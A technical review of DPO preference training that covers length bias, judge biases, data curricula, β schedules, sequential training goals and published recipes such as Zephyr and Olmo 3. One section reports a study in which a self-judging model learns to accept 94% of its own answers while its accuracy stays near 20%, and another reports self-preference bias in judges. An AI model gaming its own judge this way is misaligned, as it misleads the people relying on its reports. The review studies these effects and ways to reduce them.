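The model became a slightly better judge even though the new pairs contained no examples of judging. Its answers also became 2.3 times as long, and these win rates are not corrected for length. In a small blind comparison, the researchers themselves rated answers to 50 prompts and also preferred the later models. This makes it less likely that the gains came only from a bias towards long answers specific to GPT-4, but people may favour long answers too.

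*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) explains that the bias toward long answers compounds because long answers that win in one round make the model write longer ones in the next. The model's own implicit reward chose the pairs, and the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. With a length penalty on the reward, they were on average 21 characters shorter. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, found the same problem with a separately trained reward model and also added a length penalty.

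In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a self-rewarding model's answers stayed at about 1,550 characters over four rounds with length control. But the judge's agreement with people rose from 63.0% to 64.1% in the second round, then fell to 60.2% in the third, so the steady improvement that Yuan and colleagues saw isn't guaranteed.

Length penalties don't always work as well. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), a penalty on the reward shortened the answers from iterative DPO by only 1%, and a penalty in the DPO loss shortened them by 6%.

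### Other biases of the judge

Self-preference is another bias, though it is harder to measure than length. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), language models tend to prefer their own outputs even when they don't know who wrote them, and this tendency grows with model size and post-training. Some of this preference is legitimate, because the model's answer may be better, so the paper used judges from other model families to separate legitimate preference from bias.

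A separate reward model has biases too. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) compared iterative and offline DPO on Llama-3-8B, using the same total number of reward-model queries. Iterative DPO amplified the reward model's formatting preferences more. One iterative round on 20,000 pairs produced about as much bias as offline training on 60,000. In sample answers from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), DPO increased length, bold text and paragraph breaks when an uncorrected reward model supplied the labels. These features changed much less with a corrected reward model, which suggests that the labels caused the increases, though the comparison rests on a few examples.

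*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) provides a stronger test. Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, then judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. After two rounds of DPO at β = 0.1, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers than before.

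When Zhou replaced the judge's labels with exact matches to the known solutions and kept the algorithm and data the same, the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose by three points. This shows that repeated DPO didn't cause the inflation by itself, although the experiment isn't a neutral-label control. With Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, the inflation appeared in three of five random seeds. The gap was much smaller when Qwen could reason before answering, because there were fewer wrong answers to exploit.

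The best remedy was to make the judge solve the problem before comparing answers. A judge asked only to recompute and check still accepted 72% of the wrong answers in a test set, but accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that a program can compare, so it doesn't apply directly to chat.

### A judge that changes with the policy

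In a self-rewarding loop, each update changes the judge as well as the writer. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the changing judge by comparing it with a frozen one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety prompts and corrupted some of its labels, using GPT-5 as the standard of correctness. Both versions had the same first update, so any later difference came from the judge.

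| Initial agreement between labels and GPT-5 | Further loss in answer quality, changing judge | Further loss, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 72.1% | 12.8 points | 0.1 points |
| 17.0% | 48.8 points | 6.0 points |

These losses occurred between the first and third rounds. Most of the later damage therefore came from the feedback between writer and judge. But a frozen judge keeps its initial biases, and the reward model in *From Lists to Emojis* amplified formatting even though it was separate from the policy.

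Changing the judge's instructions can counter a bias if the developer knows which bias to correct. Ren and colleagues ran on-policy DPO on Llama-2-7B with another language model as the judge, and answers grew much longer than after ordinary RLHF. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed this growth and kept most of the gain in helpfulness, but too strong an instruction made the answers less helpful.

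## Experiments on the order of the data and on changing β during training

In several experiments, sorting preference pairs from easy to hard produced better models than shuffling them. Part of the gain may come from the learning-rate schedule, because the hardest pairs come last, when the learning rate is close to zero, and barely change the model. There is much less evidence on changing β during a run, and most of it comes from one small test that also doubled the amount of training. Changing the task had the largest effect. A model trained on mathematics and then on chat lost all its gains in mathematics.

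### What makes a pair hard

Most curricula measure a pair's difficulty by the gap between its two answers' quality scores, so a pair scored 9 and 3 is easy and one scored 7.5 and 7 is hard. Curri-DPO (Pattnaik et al., 2024) builds several pairs from the ranked answers to each prompt and trains on them from easy to hard.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that about half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have a score gap of less than one point. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three score-gap bands, and its AlpacaEval scores were lower for the bands with smaller gaps.

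Pang and colleagues suspect likelihood displacement, but their measurements fit that explanation poorly. Razin and colleagues traced displacement to pairs of similar answers, but in Pang and colleagues' data, the answers in pairs with small gaps tended to differ more in meaning. Remedies for displacement, such as filtering by CHES score or adding a likelihood term, also scored below plain DPO in these tests.

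Unreliable labels are a simpler explanation. If 55% of judges prefer answer A to answer B, a single judge's label is wrong 45% of the time, and DPO still keeps raising the probability of the answer labelled as better relative to the other.

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, add the difficulty of the prompt as a second dimension. For each prompt, they sample ten answers, measure each answer's perplexity with a separate model, and take the standard deviation of the perplexities. A high standard deviation suggests that the prompt allows many kinds of answer. This measure had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings of complexity and 0.12 with the score gap, so most of the information it provides is not already in the score gap.

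They justify the two dimensions by analysing noise in the gradient, but one step looks wrong. They claim that small-gap pairs keep the margin near zero and that this makes the weight σ(−βΔ) swing between 0 and 1. But a margin near zero gives a weight near 0.5, so the weights should vary least there. The support for the method therefore comes from its experiments.

### Gains over shuffled data

Li and colleagues divided each dataset into nine groups by prompt difficulty and score gap, with three levels of each, and trained on one group after another. Each stage also included some pairs from the previous stage. The table gives Arena-Hard scores averaged over five seeds, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.1 points.

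| Order of the data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled (plain DPO) | 35.2 | 30.5 |
| Nine stages, pairs assigned at random | 34.5 | 29.5 |
| Sorted by prompt difficulty | 35.9 | 30.8 |
| Sorted by score gap | 38.5 | 33.2 |
| Sorted by both, best fixed order | 41.2 | 36.2 |
| Sorted by both, order chosen during training | 41.8 | 36.5 |

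The most useful control is the second row, where the runs had the same stages and the same rule for renewing the reference model, but no sorting. They did slightly worse than plain DPO, so splitting the run into stages doesn't explain the gains. Sorting by score gap improved on plain DPO by about 3 points, and using both measures improved on it by about 6.

In the last row, the method picks the next group according to how much the validation loss has been falling. Its order on UltraFeedback closely resembled the best fixed one (a rank correlation of 0.82), so choosing the order this way gained little. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model improved too, from 48.5 with plain DPO to 53.2 with the combined curriculum. In a blind comparison, people preferred the combined curriculum's answers 58% of the time and plain DPO's 27% of the time.

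All these runs used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Sharing the same settings makes the comparison fair in one sense, but nobody tuned them for shuffled data. The best β for plain DPO on similar models has often been nearer 0.01, so tuning the shuffled baseline might narrow the gap.

### Dropping hard pairs, or imitating them

If small-gap pairs do harm, a developer could leave them out. SelectiveDPO, a method by Gao and colleagues, measures each pair's difficulty by its DPO loss under models that weren't trained on that pair, sorts the pairs from easy to hard, and discards the hardest.

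Pang and colleagues propose an alternative called MixDPO. It trains on the easier pairs with DPO, in order of difficulty, and then runs SFT on the chosen answers of the hardest pairs. For UltraFeedback those were 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5, about 12% of the data. They compared the methods on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

| Starting model and data | Plain DPO | SelectiveDPO | MixDPO |
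|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B after SFT, UltraFeedback | 9.4% | 8.9% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B after SFT, UltraFeedback | 5.1% | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after SFT, UltraFeedback | 2.4% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT, Argilla-7k | 2.9% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO's data | 19.5% | 3.3% | 29.5% |

Removing hard pairs beat plain DPO in only two of the five comparisons, both by less than a point. The score in the last row fell so far that a failed training run seems a more likely cause than the missing pairs. Without length control, SelectiveDPO looked much better in the first row, winning 30.4% against 16.8% for plain DPO. Such a wide gap between the scores with and without length control usually means long answers, so sorting by score gap may teach a model to write longer answers.

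MixDPO's lead in the table is less certain than it looks. On Arena-Hard, the same Llama model scored 16.6% with MixDPO and 20.4% with plain DPO. The main comparisons used plain DPO models released by SimPO's developers, whereas MixDPO's learning rate was tuned on the new set-up. MixDPO's win rate also fell from 14.4% to 8.7%, below plain DPO, when Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth. Either DPO does great damage when it trains on the very hardest pairs, or results vary a lot from run to run. Pang and colleagues report no repeated runs that could show which explanation is right.

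Raising the cut-off so that half of the pairs went to SFT lowered the score to 3.8%, about where the model had started. This doesn't prove that medium-gap pairs are useful for DPO, because SFT on a large share of this dataset is harmful on its own. SFT on all the chosen answers, with no DPO, scored 0.3%.

### What a decaying learning rate does to the last pairs

With shuffled data, every pair has the same chance of arriving early, when the learning rate is high. Sorting removes that balance. Under Adam the size of an update follows the learning rate, so the sum of the learning rates over a stretch of training is a rough measure of how much influence its pairs have. With a 10% warm-up followed by a cosine decay to zero, the shares are:

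| Part of the run | Share of the summed learning rate |
|---|---|
| First third (easiest pairs) | 54% |
| Middle third | 39% |
| Last third (hardest pairs) | 7% |
| Last tenth alone | 0.2% |

When pairs are sorted from easy to hard, a cosine schedule makes the learning rate so low by the end that training on the hardest tenth is almost the same as dropping it. Li and colleagues list a cosine schedule. If it ran once across all nine stages, the hardest group got about 0.3% of the total learning rate, compared with 11% in a shuffled run. Pang and colleagues also used a cosine schedule.

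Sorted and shuffled runs therefore differ in both the order of the pairs and the weight each pair gets. A curriculum could do better only because it gives less weight to unreliable labels. The random-stage control doesn't rule this out, since its last stage was no harder than its first. The two effects could be separated by running both orders at a constant learning rate, or by giving each pair in a shuffled run the weight it had in the sorted one.

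The simplest way to give the hard pairs more influence on the model is to restart the learning-rate schedule at each stage, as *CoRe* does when its data change. If the hard pairs are mostly noise, letting the learning rate decay over them does no harm, but leaving them out would save compute.

None of the curriculum studies here retuned β or the peak learning rate from stage to stage. β-DPO found that a smaller β suits pairs of similar quality, which is a reason to try lowering β as a curriculum moves from easy to hard.

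### Renewing the reference model at each stage

A second problem with keeping the reference fixed during a curriculum is that the policy has already moved away from it when training reaches the hard pairs. Their margins therefore don't start at zero, and training concentrates on the pairs whose margins earlier stages made negative. If those margins are negative because the pairs are mislabelled, a developer would not want training to concentrate on these pairs.

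*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* adds an argument about saturation. If the original reference favours the rejected answer by 60 nats, then at β = 0.1 the pair has almost no weight left once the margin reaches 40 nats, even though the policy still favours the rejected answer by 20 nats. Renewing the reference restores the weight, so training can reverse the remaining preference.

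The paper tests this on LLaVA, a family of models that answer questions about images, using a DPO-based loss that also compares matching and mismatched images. It defines difficulty by combining the model's uncertainty with two measures of how the images in a pair relate, rather than by a score gap. Training uses 5,000 easy pairs, then 9,000 medium and 7,000 hard ones, with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and renews the reference model after each stage. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 model described things that weren't in the image on two benchmarks.

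| Sorted by difficulty | Reference renewed | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 9.0% | 41.7% |
| No | Yes | 9.0% | 39.6% |
| Yes | No | 9.7% | 37.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.0% | 32.3% |

Sorting without renewal was slightly worse than doing neither on the first benchmark, and combining the two was best on both benchmarks. We would expect this pattern from the argument, but the benchmarks are small enough that chance could account for the difference on either one. Object HalBench has 300 test cases, so the fall from 9.0% to 7.0% is six cases, and MMHal-Bench has 96 questions.

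Reversing the order gave a clearer result. The error rate on Object HalBench rose from 10.0% after the hard stage to 12.3% after the easy one, slightly above the 12.0% of the model before training. In the normal order, it ended at 7.0%. However, most of the easy pairs came from a different dataset of human-corrected text, so the reversal also changed which kind of data came last. Even in the normal order, the hard stage did not always help. For both LLaVA-1.5 models, scores on MMHal-Bench and on a test of general conversation peaked after the medium stage.

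Every 100 updates, Li and colleagues estimate the KL divergence between the policy and the reference, and they replace the reference with a copy of the policy if the estimate exceeds 0.05. Arena-Hard scores were 40.1 with a threshold of 0.03, 41.2 with 0.05 and 39.2 with 0.10. These differences are not much larger than the spread between seeds, and the comparison has no run with a fixed reference.

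They define their drift estimate on answers from the current policy, but to save time they compute it from the log-probabilities used in the DPO loss, which cover only the answers in the dataset. When displacement makes both answers in a pair less probable, the estimate turns negative and would never reach the threshold, however far the policy had moved. A developer copying this rule could avoid the problem by measuring drift on answers newly generated by the current policy.

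### Changing β partway through a run

If the reference stays fixed, changing β leaves the margins unchanged and mainly affects each pair's weight. A pair with a margin of 50 nats has a weight of 0.27 at β = 0.02 and 0.38 at β = 0.01. Lowering β therefore increases the weight of pairs that training had nearly finished with. It also moves a pair's optimal margin, if it has one, further from zero.

Raising β can pull the policy back towards the reference model only on pairs with a finite optimum, and pairs with a single label have none. On typical preference data, a late increase in β would therefore slow further drift on well-separated pairs but would not undo earlier drift.

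Pollanen tested lowering β during training on Mistral-7B. One set of runs made 200 updates at β = 0.01, and the other made 200 updates at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. Scores are averaged over five seeds on the same probe questions as in his β sweep. A positive score means the model favours the correct answer.

| Ability | 0.01 throughout | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
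| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resistance to false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen concludes that training at a high β causes losses that persist after β is lowered, and he advises against starting high and lowering it. The difference was in the same direction in all five seeds, so something about the high-to-low schedule probably did harm.

The obvious explanation is that the second path trained for twice as many updates. With AdamW, β values of 0.02 and 0.01 produce first steps of almost the same size, so the second path isn't very different from 400 updates at 0.01. Over-optimisation from the extra training could produce the whole effect. The paper doesn't include a run of 400 updates at 0.01, which would show whether it did, or a run that went from 0.01 to 0.02, which would show whether the order matters. It also doesn't specify whether the reference model or the learning-rate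 schedule restarted when β changed, and either would affect how far the policy moved.

*Capability Traps in DPO* appears to be the later version of this study. Its summary also describes lasting damage after a period of aggressive training, but to mathematics and formatting instead of logic and formatting. The summary doesn't mention a comparison with a gentler run of equal length, so the same objection applies.

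The gains from ε-DPO may come mostly from lowering β during training, which would suggest instead that a falling β helps, but this evidence is also indirect. For now there is no good reason to rule out lowering β or to expect it to help much.

### Training on one preference after another

After using DPO to train a model for one goal, such as helpfulness, developers often train it for another, such as safety. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the first goal. For each of four datasets, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on two sets of preference pairs, one after the other, in both orders. Every stage used a β of 0.3, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and a copy of the model from the start of that stage as the reference.

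Each model's score was the share of held-out pairs on which it favoured the chosen answer more strongly than the original model did. The original model scores 50% by definition.

| Dataset | First goal, then second | First goal after stage 1 | First goal after stage 2 | Second goal after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% | 57.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% | 59.7% |
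| HelpSteer2 | Verbose, coherent | 86.1% | 80.1% | 59.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherent, verbose | 66.0% | 57.0% | 83.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% | 95.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, honest | 85.1% | 87.8% | 86.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Honest, instruction-following | 82.4% | 84.1% | 87.9% |

The score on the first goal fell in five of the eight runs, but never back to 50%. On UltraFeedback the second stage improved it, because the two goals reward much the same answers. Training on instruction-following alone had already raised the honesty score to 84%. The second stage changed the LoRA weights by 16% of their size in the UltraFeedback runs, compared with 4.5% to 9% in the others, so the first goal's score depended more on how compatible the two goals were than on how much the weights changed.

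The order of the data affected the final models less than you would expect from the losses. On HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness first gave scores about 2 points higher for both helpfulness and harmlessness. With 1,000 test pairs per goal and only one seed, this gap could be due to chance.

One of the losses would not have shown up in the average margin. When training on harmlessness followed training on helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled, but the share of pairs on which the model favoured the chosen answer fell by 10 percentage points. A few pairs with very large margins must have pulled the average up.

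Bhandari and colleagues looked for direct conflict between the goals by comparing the gradients of the two losses during the second stage. They found cosines between −0.007 and +0.028, which are nearly orthogonal, and took this as evidence that the second goal doesn't directly oppose the first. That conclusion may be premature, because the LoRA weights have 84 million dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.0001 in magnitude. A cosine of −0.007 is far larger in magnitude than that, and slight opposition repeated over hundreds of updates can add up.

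Keeping the original reference in the second stage might not have helped much either, because the DPO loss does not directly penalise changes on the old prompts, whichever reference the developer uses. A larger β or a lower learning rate would protect the first goal only by making the model learn less of the second.

Mixing some old pairs into the new data is a more direct protection. At each new difficulty stage, Li and colleagues add pairs from the previous stage, equal to 20% of the current stage's data. Their Arena-Hard score was 41.2 with this mixing and 39.8 without it. Nobody has reported the same test for the pairs of goals in the table.

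### Mathematics before chat, chat before mathematics, or both together

Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO to compare task orders, again starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one run, they took a model already trained on chat and trained it further on 100,000 mathematics problems. In another, they trained a mathematics model on 100,000 chat prompts. A third run mixed the two tasks in every batch. GPT-4o judged the chat benchmarks.

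| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 23.7% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Mathematics only | 58.7% | 32.9% | 36.2% | 34.9% |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 15.0% | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7% | 30.4% | 71.9% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 13.2% | 78.8% | 61.2% |
| Both together | 57.3% | 31.7% | 65.6% | 57.1% |

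When the model trained on chat last, it ended 14 points below its starting accuracy on MATH500, slightly worse than a model that had never trained on mathematics. This happened even though the team chose checkpoints by their average reward on both tasks. When the model trained on mathematics last, it recovered most of its mathematics performance, and its chat scores also rose.

That rise is odd, because training on mathematics alone had improved chat only a little. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the chat benchmarks contain some mathematics and coding questions, which a reward model scores badly and a checking program scores well. Another possibility, which the experiment can't distinguish from the first, is that the second stage reduced tendencies the chat model had acquired from its reward model, such as writing at length.

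The runs also differed in the amount of data. The chat-only model trained on 1,000 prompts, while the model that finished with chat trained on 100,000 in that stage. The second model's AlpacaEval score of 78.8%, the best in the table, may be due more to the extra chat prompts than to training on mathematics first.

The forgetting here was far more severe than in Bhandari and colleagues' experiments. Their second stages lasted at most 875 updates on fixed pairs, whereas these runs could last up to 15,000 updates, with the model generating new answers throughout. Training with a reward model that favours long, agreeable prose does nothing to preserve a policy's arithmetic, and these runs were long enough for that ability to be lost.

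The model trained on mixed tasks scored within 1.4 points of the mathematics specialist on MATH500 and beat the chat specialist on both chat benchmarks, though it scored somewhat lower on chat than the two sequential runs. A developer who cares about both abilities could reasonably mix the tasks or put the one with checkable answers last. Each row is a single training run on one model, but the 24-point gap in mathematics between the mixed run and the run that ended with chat is too large to attribute to the choice of seed.

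## The settings that model developers have published

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained two 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models with the same DPO loss and the same β, but gave one a learning rate more than twelve times the other's. The models also differed in the length of their answers, their earlier training and their preference pairs, so the two rates don't show which difference mattered. Most published recipes have this limitation. Some teams copy β from an earlier recipe, so agreement between recipes is weaker evidence than it looks.

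### Four recipes side by side

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) gives the settings for one of the first influential DPO models. *Olmo 3* gives the settings for two Think models, which reason at length before answering, and an Instruct model, which answers directly.

| | Zephyr 7B | Olmo 3 Think 7B | Olmo 3 Think 32B | Olmo 3 Instruct 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Standard | Length-normalised | Length-normalised | Length-normalised |
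| β | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Peak learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pairs per batch | 32 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Pairs in the dataset | About 64,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 | 260,000 |
| Epochs | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Updates (approximate) | 6,000 | 1,170 | 1,560 | 2,030 |
| Sum of learning rates | 0.0015 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.0010 |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. Each schedule warms up and then decays linearly, so the sum of the learning rates over training is half the peak rate times the number of updates. This sum is a rough guide to how far Adam can move the weights. By this measure, Zephyr's weights could move further than Olmo 3 Instruct's, despite its lower peak rate, because its training had three times as many updates. The sums for the Think models were about a twentieth of Instruct's.

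All four models had a single round of DPO on pairs fixed in advance, so their settings can't be used to choose β when a model keeps generating its own pairs. Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 project, used the same loss and β as Olmo 3, with about 271,000 pairs for its 8-billion-parameter model and 334,000 for its 70-billion-parameter one. A β of 0.1 worked best in Hugging Face's sweep for SmolLM3, but the sweep used the APO-zero loss, so the number isn't directly comparable with the others.

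The *Olmo 3* team tuned the learning rate and the amount of data but kept β at 5. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) later reused this β and Olmo 3's Instruct learning rate. Their results show that β = 5 is workable, but not that it is better than 2 or 10. The second study also compared other losses and adjusted β for each, using 2.0 for SimPO and 0.1 for IPO.

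### How long to train

Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr with DPO well past the point of overfitting. The model ordered essentially all its training pairs correctly after one epoch, but got its best chat scores after three. GPT-4 had rated the answers in the training data and also judged both chat benchmarks, so fitting GPT-4's preferences more closely could have raised the scores without making the answers better for people. Longer DPO training made the model worse if SFT had lasted more than one epoch. A model trained with DPO but no SFT never learned the format that separates the turns of a conversation. It scored 4.76 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.64 for SFT alone and 7.00 for one epoch of each.

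The *Olmo 3* team found that the best stopping point depended on the task. Scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until training had used about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or declined. Scores on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, were still rising at that point. Each run made one pass through its data, so a larger dataset also meant more updates. The team used dataset size and the learning rate to control the total amount of training. Its final datasets are larger than the sizes at which AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic stopped improving, probably as a compromise between tasks.

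The Tülu 3 team found that adding pairs with new prompts kept improving several benchmarks up to the full dataset. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining answers to the same prompts brought no average gain, and scores on GSM8K and AlpacaEval fell slightly. This suggests that extra updates alone did not help, at least on that dataset.

### Delta learning: pairing a strong model with a weak one

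For most of Olmo 3's preference pairs, a strong model wrote the chosen answer and a weak model wrote the rejected one. The team assumed that the strong model's answer was better, without comparing the two. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) had argued that a model can learn more from the difference in quality within a pair, the delta, than from either answer alone.

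Their simplest test counted bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 per answer, and every training answer in the table contained fewer.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards its examples. DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, and overshot the examples so badly that the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Traits grew similarly when researchers repeated DPO with labels that always favoured the newer model.

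Geng and colleagues proved that the idea works in logistic regression, a simple classifier. Let $\alpha_0$ be the cosine between the student's parameters and the true ones, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ the same for the models that supply the chosen and rejected labels. The useful part of the training signal is

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)\,(1-\alpha_0^2)$$

It is positive whenever the chosen labels come from the better model, even if both models are worse than the student. With $\alpha_c$ = 0.5 and $\alpha_r$ = 0.3, it is 0.072 for a student at 0.8 and 0.020 for one at 0.95, so a stronger student gains less. The two models' errors also affect the student, but in high dimensions they mostly point in directions unrelated to the student's own errors. They still accumulate, so the guarantee covers only a limited amount of training. The loss in the proof has no sigmoid, so pairs never saturate as they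 do in DPO.

The method also worked on a real post-training task. Geng and colleagues started with Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. They trained it to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average rose to 63.4, although the larger Qwen model averaged only 57.5. The official Tülu 3 DPO model scored 63.0, using pairs from much stronger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o labelling.

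Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the difference in quality grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, after which the gains levelled off. Two pairings made the student model worse. In both, answers from the 72-billion-parameter model were preferred to those from one of the next two sizes down. The log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers fell during training on these pairs. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected answers were much better than the student's own, so DPO was training it away from good behaviour.

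For the Think models, the *Olmo 3* team took chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B. In a development run, DPO raised the 7B model's average score from 70.3 to 72.9, while more SFT on the chosen answers lowered it to 64.5. Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on the same tests, so the chosen answers came from a stronger model than the one being trained, unlike in the Tülu experiment. The team suggests that the extra SFT lowered the score because the chosen answers were weaker than the SFT data the model had already learned from.

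The Instruct model's pairs came from several sources, which the team compared on a development checkpoint:

| Preference pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 |
| Data from the earlier OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Answers from newer models, with a newer GPT judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
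| Qwen3 32B preferred to Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Both of the last two kinds | 60.4 |

Better models and a better judge did not improve results by themselves, probably because nearly all the answers were now good. Zephyr's developers had picked the rejected answer at random from the three lower-scoring ones to make the task harder. Random choice may have been enough in 2023, when the models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers varied more in quality.

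### DPO before reinforcement learning

Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 both put DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning (RL) with rewards that a program can check. *Olmo 3* tested whether the DPO stage was worth keeping by running 1,000 RL steps on the 7B Think model with and without DPO first, and averaged the scores over ten benchmarks, including the programming test LiveCodeBench.

| Stages | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
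|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

The average score was 2.2 points higher when RL started from the DPO model. The starting point made almost no difference on instruction following, which RL trained directly. On LiveCodeBench, the whole gain came from DPO, and RL did not raise the score further.

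The DPO model may also have given RL more problems to learn from. Its next-token probabilities were more concentrated than the SFT model's, but it solved more AIME problems at least once in 32 attempts. An algorithm like GRPO gets no training signal from problems that the model always fails, so even an occasional success on a hard problem is useful.

These scores come from one evaluation of each model. Longer RL might narrow the gap, since the 32B Think model was still improving after 2,300 RL steps, but DPO needs less compute. A full sweep of learning rates for the 32B model took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs for each run, whereas the first RL runs took about five days on more than 200 GPUs.

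For the Instruct model, the DPO checkpoint with the best benchmark scores was not the best starting point for RL. Chosen answers tended to be longer than rejected ones, by more than 500 tokens in a fifth of the pairs, and the length-normalised loss didn't stop the model from learning to write long answers. The team therefore kept only chat pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO but led to a better model after RL. Training from the wordier checkpoint tended to become unstable or get worse sooner. The team's explanation for the 7B model is that RL limited answers to about 8,000 tokens, so a concise model could fit more reasoning into each answer.

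RL also reversed some of DPO's gains. The 32B Instruct model's AlpacaEval score rose from 42.2% to 69.7% with DPO, then fell to 59.8% with RL, while its accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose at both stages. Olmo 3's RL had no KL penalty, so the loss had no term to keep the policy near the DPO model. For the Instruct model, the team ran RL from two DPO checkpoints, one with the best scores and one that did better in informal testing, and chose between them afterwards. This is sensible for anyone planning an RL stage, because choosing on DPO scores alone would have meant picking the wordier model.

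### Why the learning rates differ so much

Within Olmo 3, the learning rate differed much more between the Think and Instruct models than between model sizes. The 7B and 32B Think models used almost the same rate.

Answer length is one plausible reason. If training shifts the log-probability of each token by the same average amount, the total shift is sixteen times as large for an 8,000-token answer as for a 500-token one. A long chain of reasoning also has more places where a small change can lead to an error. The length-normalised loss doesn't prevent this, because its β of 5 is equivalent to a standard β of about 0.01 for 500-token answers but only 0.0006 for 8,000-token ones.

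The Instruct model also had more room to improve. DPO raised its MATH score from 65.1% to 79.6%, while the 7B Think model began at 94.4% and fell to 92.4%. The higher learning rate may be part of the reason Instruct changed more, but no published run gives the two models the same pairs or swaps their learning rates, so the causes can't be separated. Mahadik and colleagues' sweep on the Instruct pairs supports the higher rate for chat. Their best overall setting for Qwen3-8B was a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with a standard β of 0.01, which matches Olmo 3 Instruct if answers average 500 tokens.

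The Think learning rates would also be too small to train BF16 weights without a 32-bit copy. A BF16 weight of 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, more than a thousand times larger than 8 × 10⁻⁸, so rounding would erase nearly every update.

### Defaults in training tools

Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide to the company's Tinker training service, recommends starting with β = 0.1, the same as Zephyr's, and a learning rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. The lowest rate in that range equals Olmo 3 Instruct's peak rate, and the highest is 125 times the 7B Think model's rate. Part of the difference is probably due to Tinker being built around LoRA, which usually needs a higher learning rate than training all the weights.

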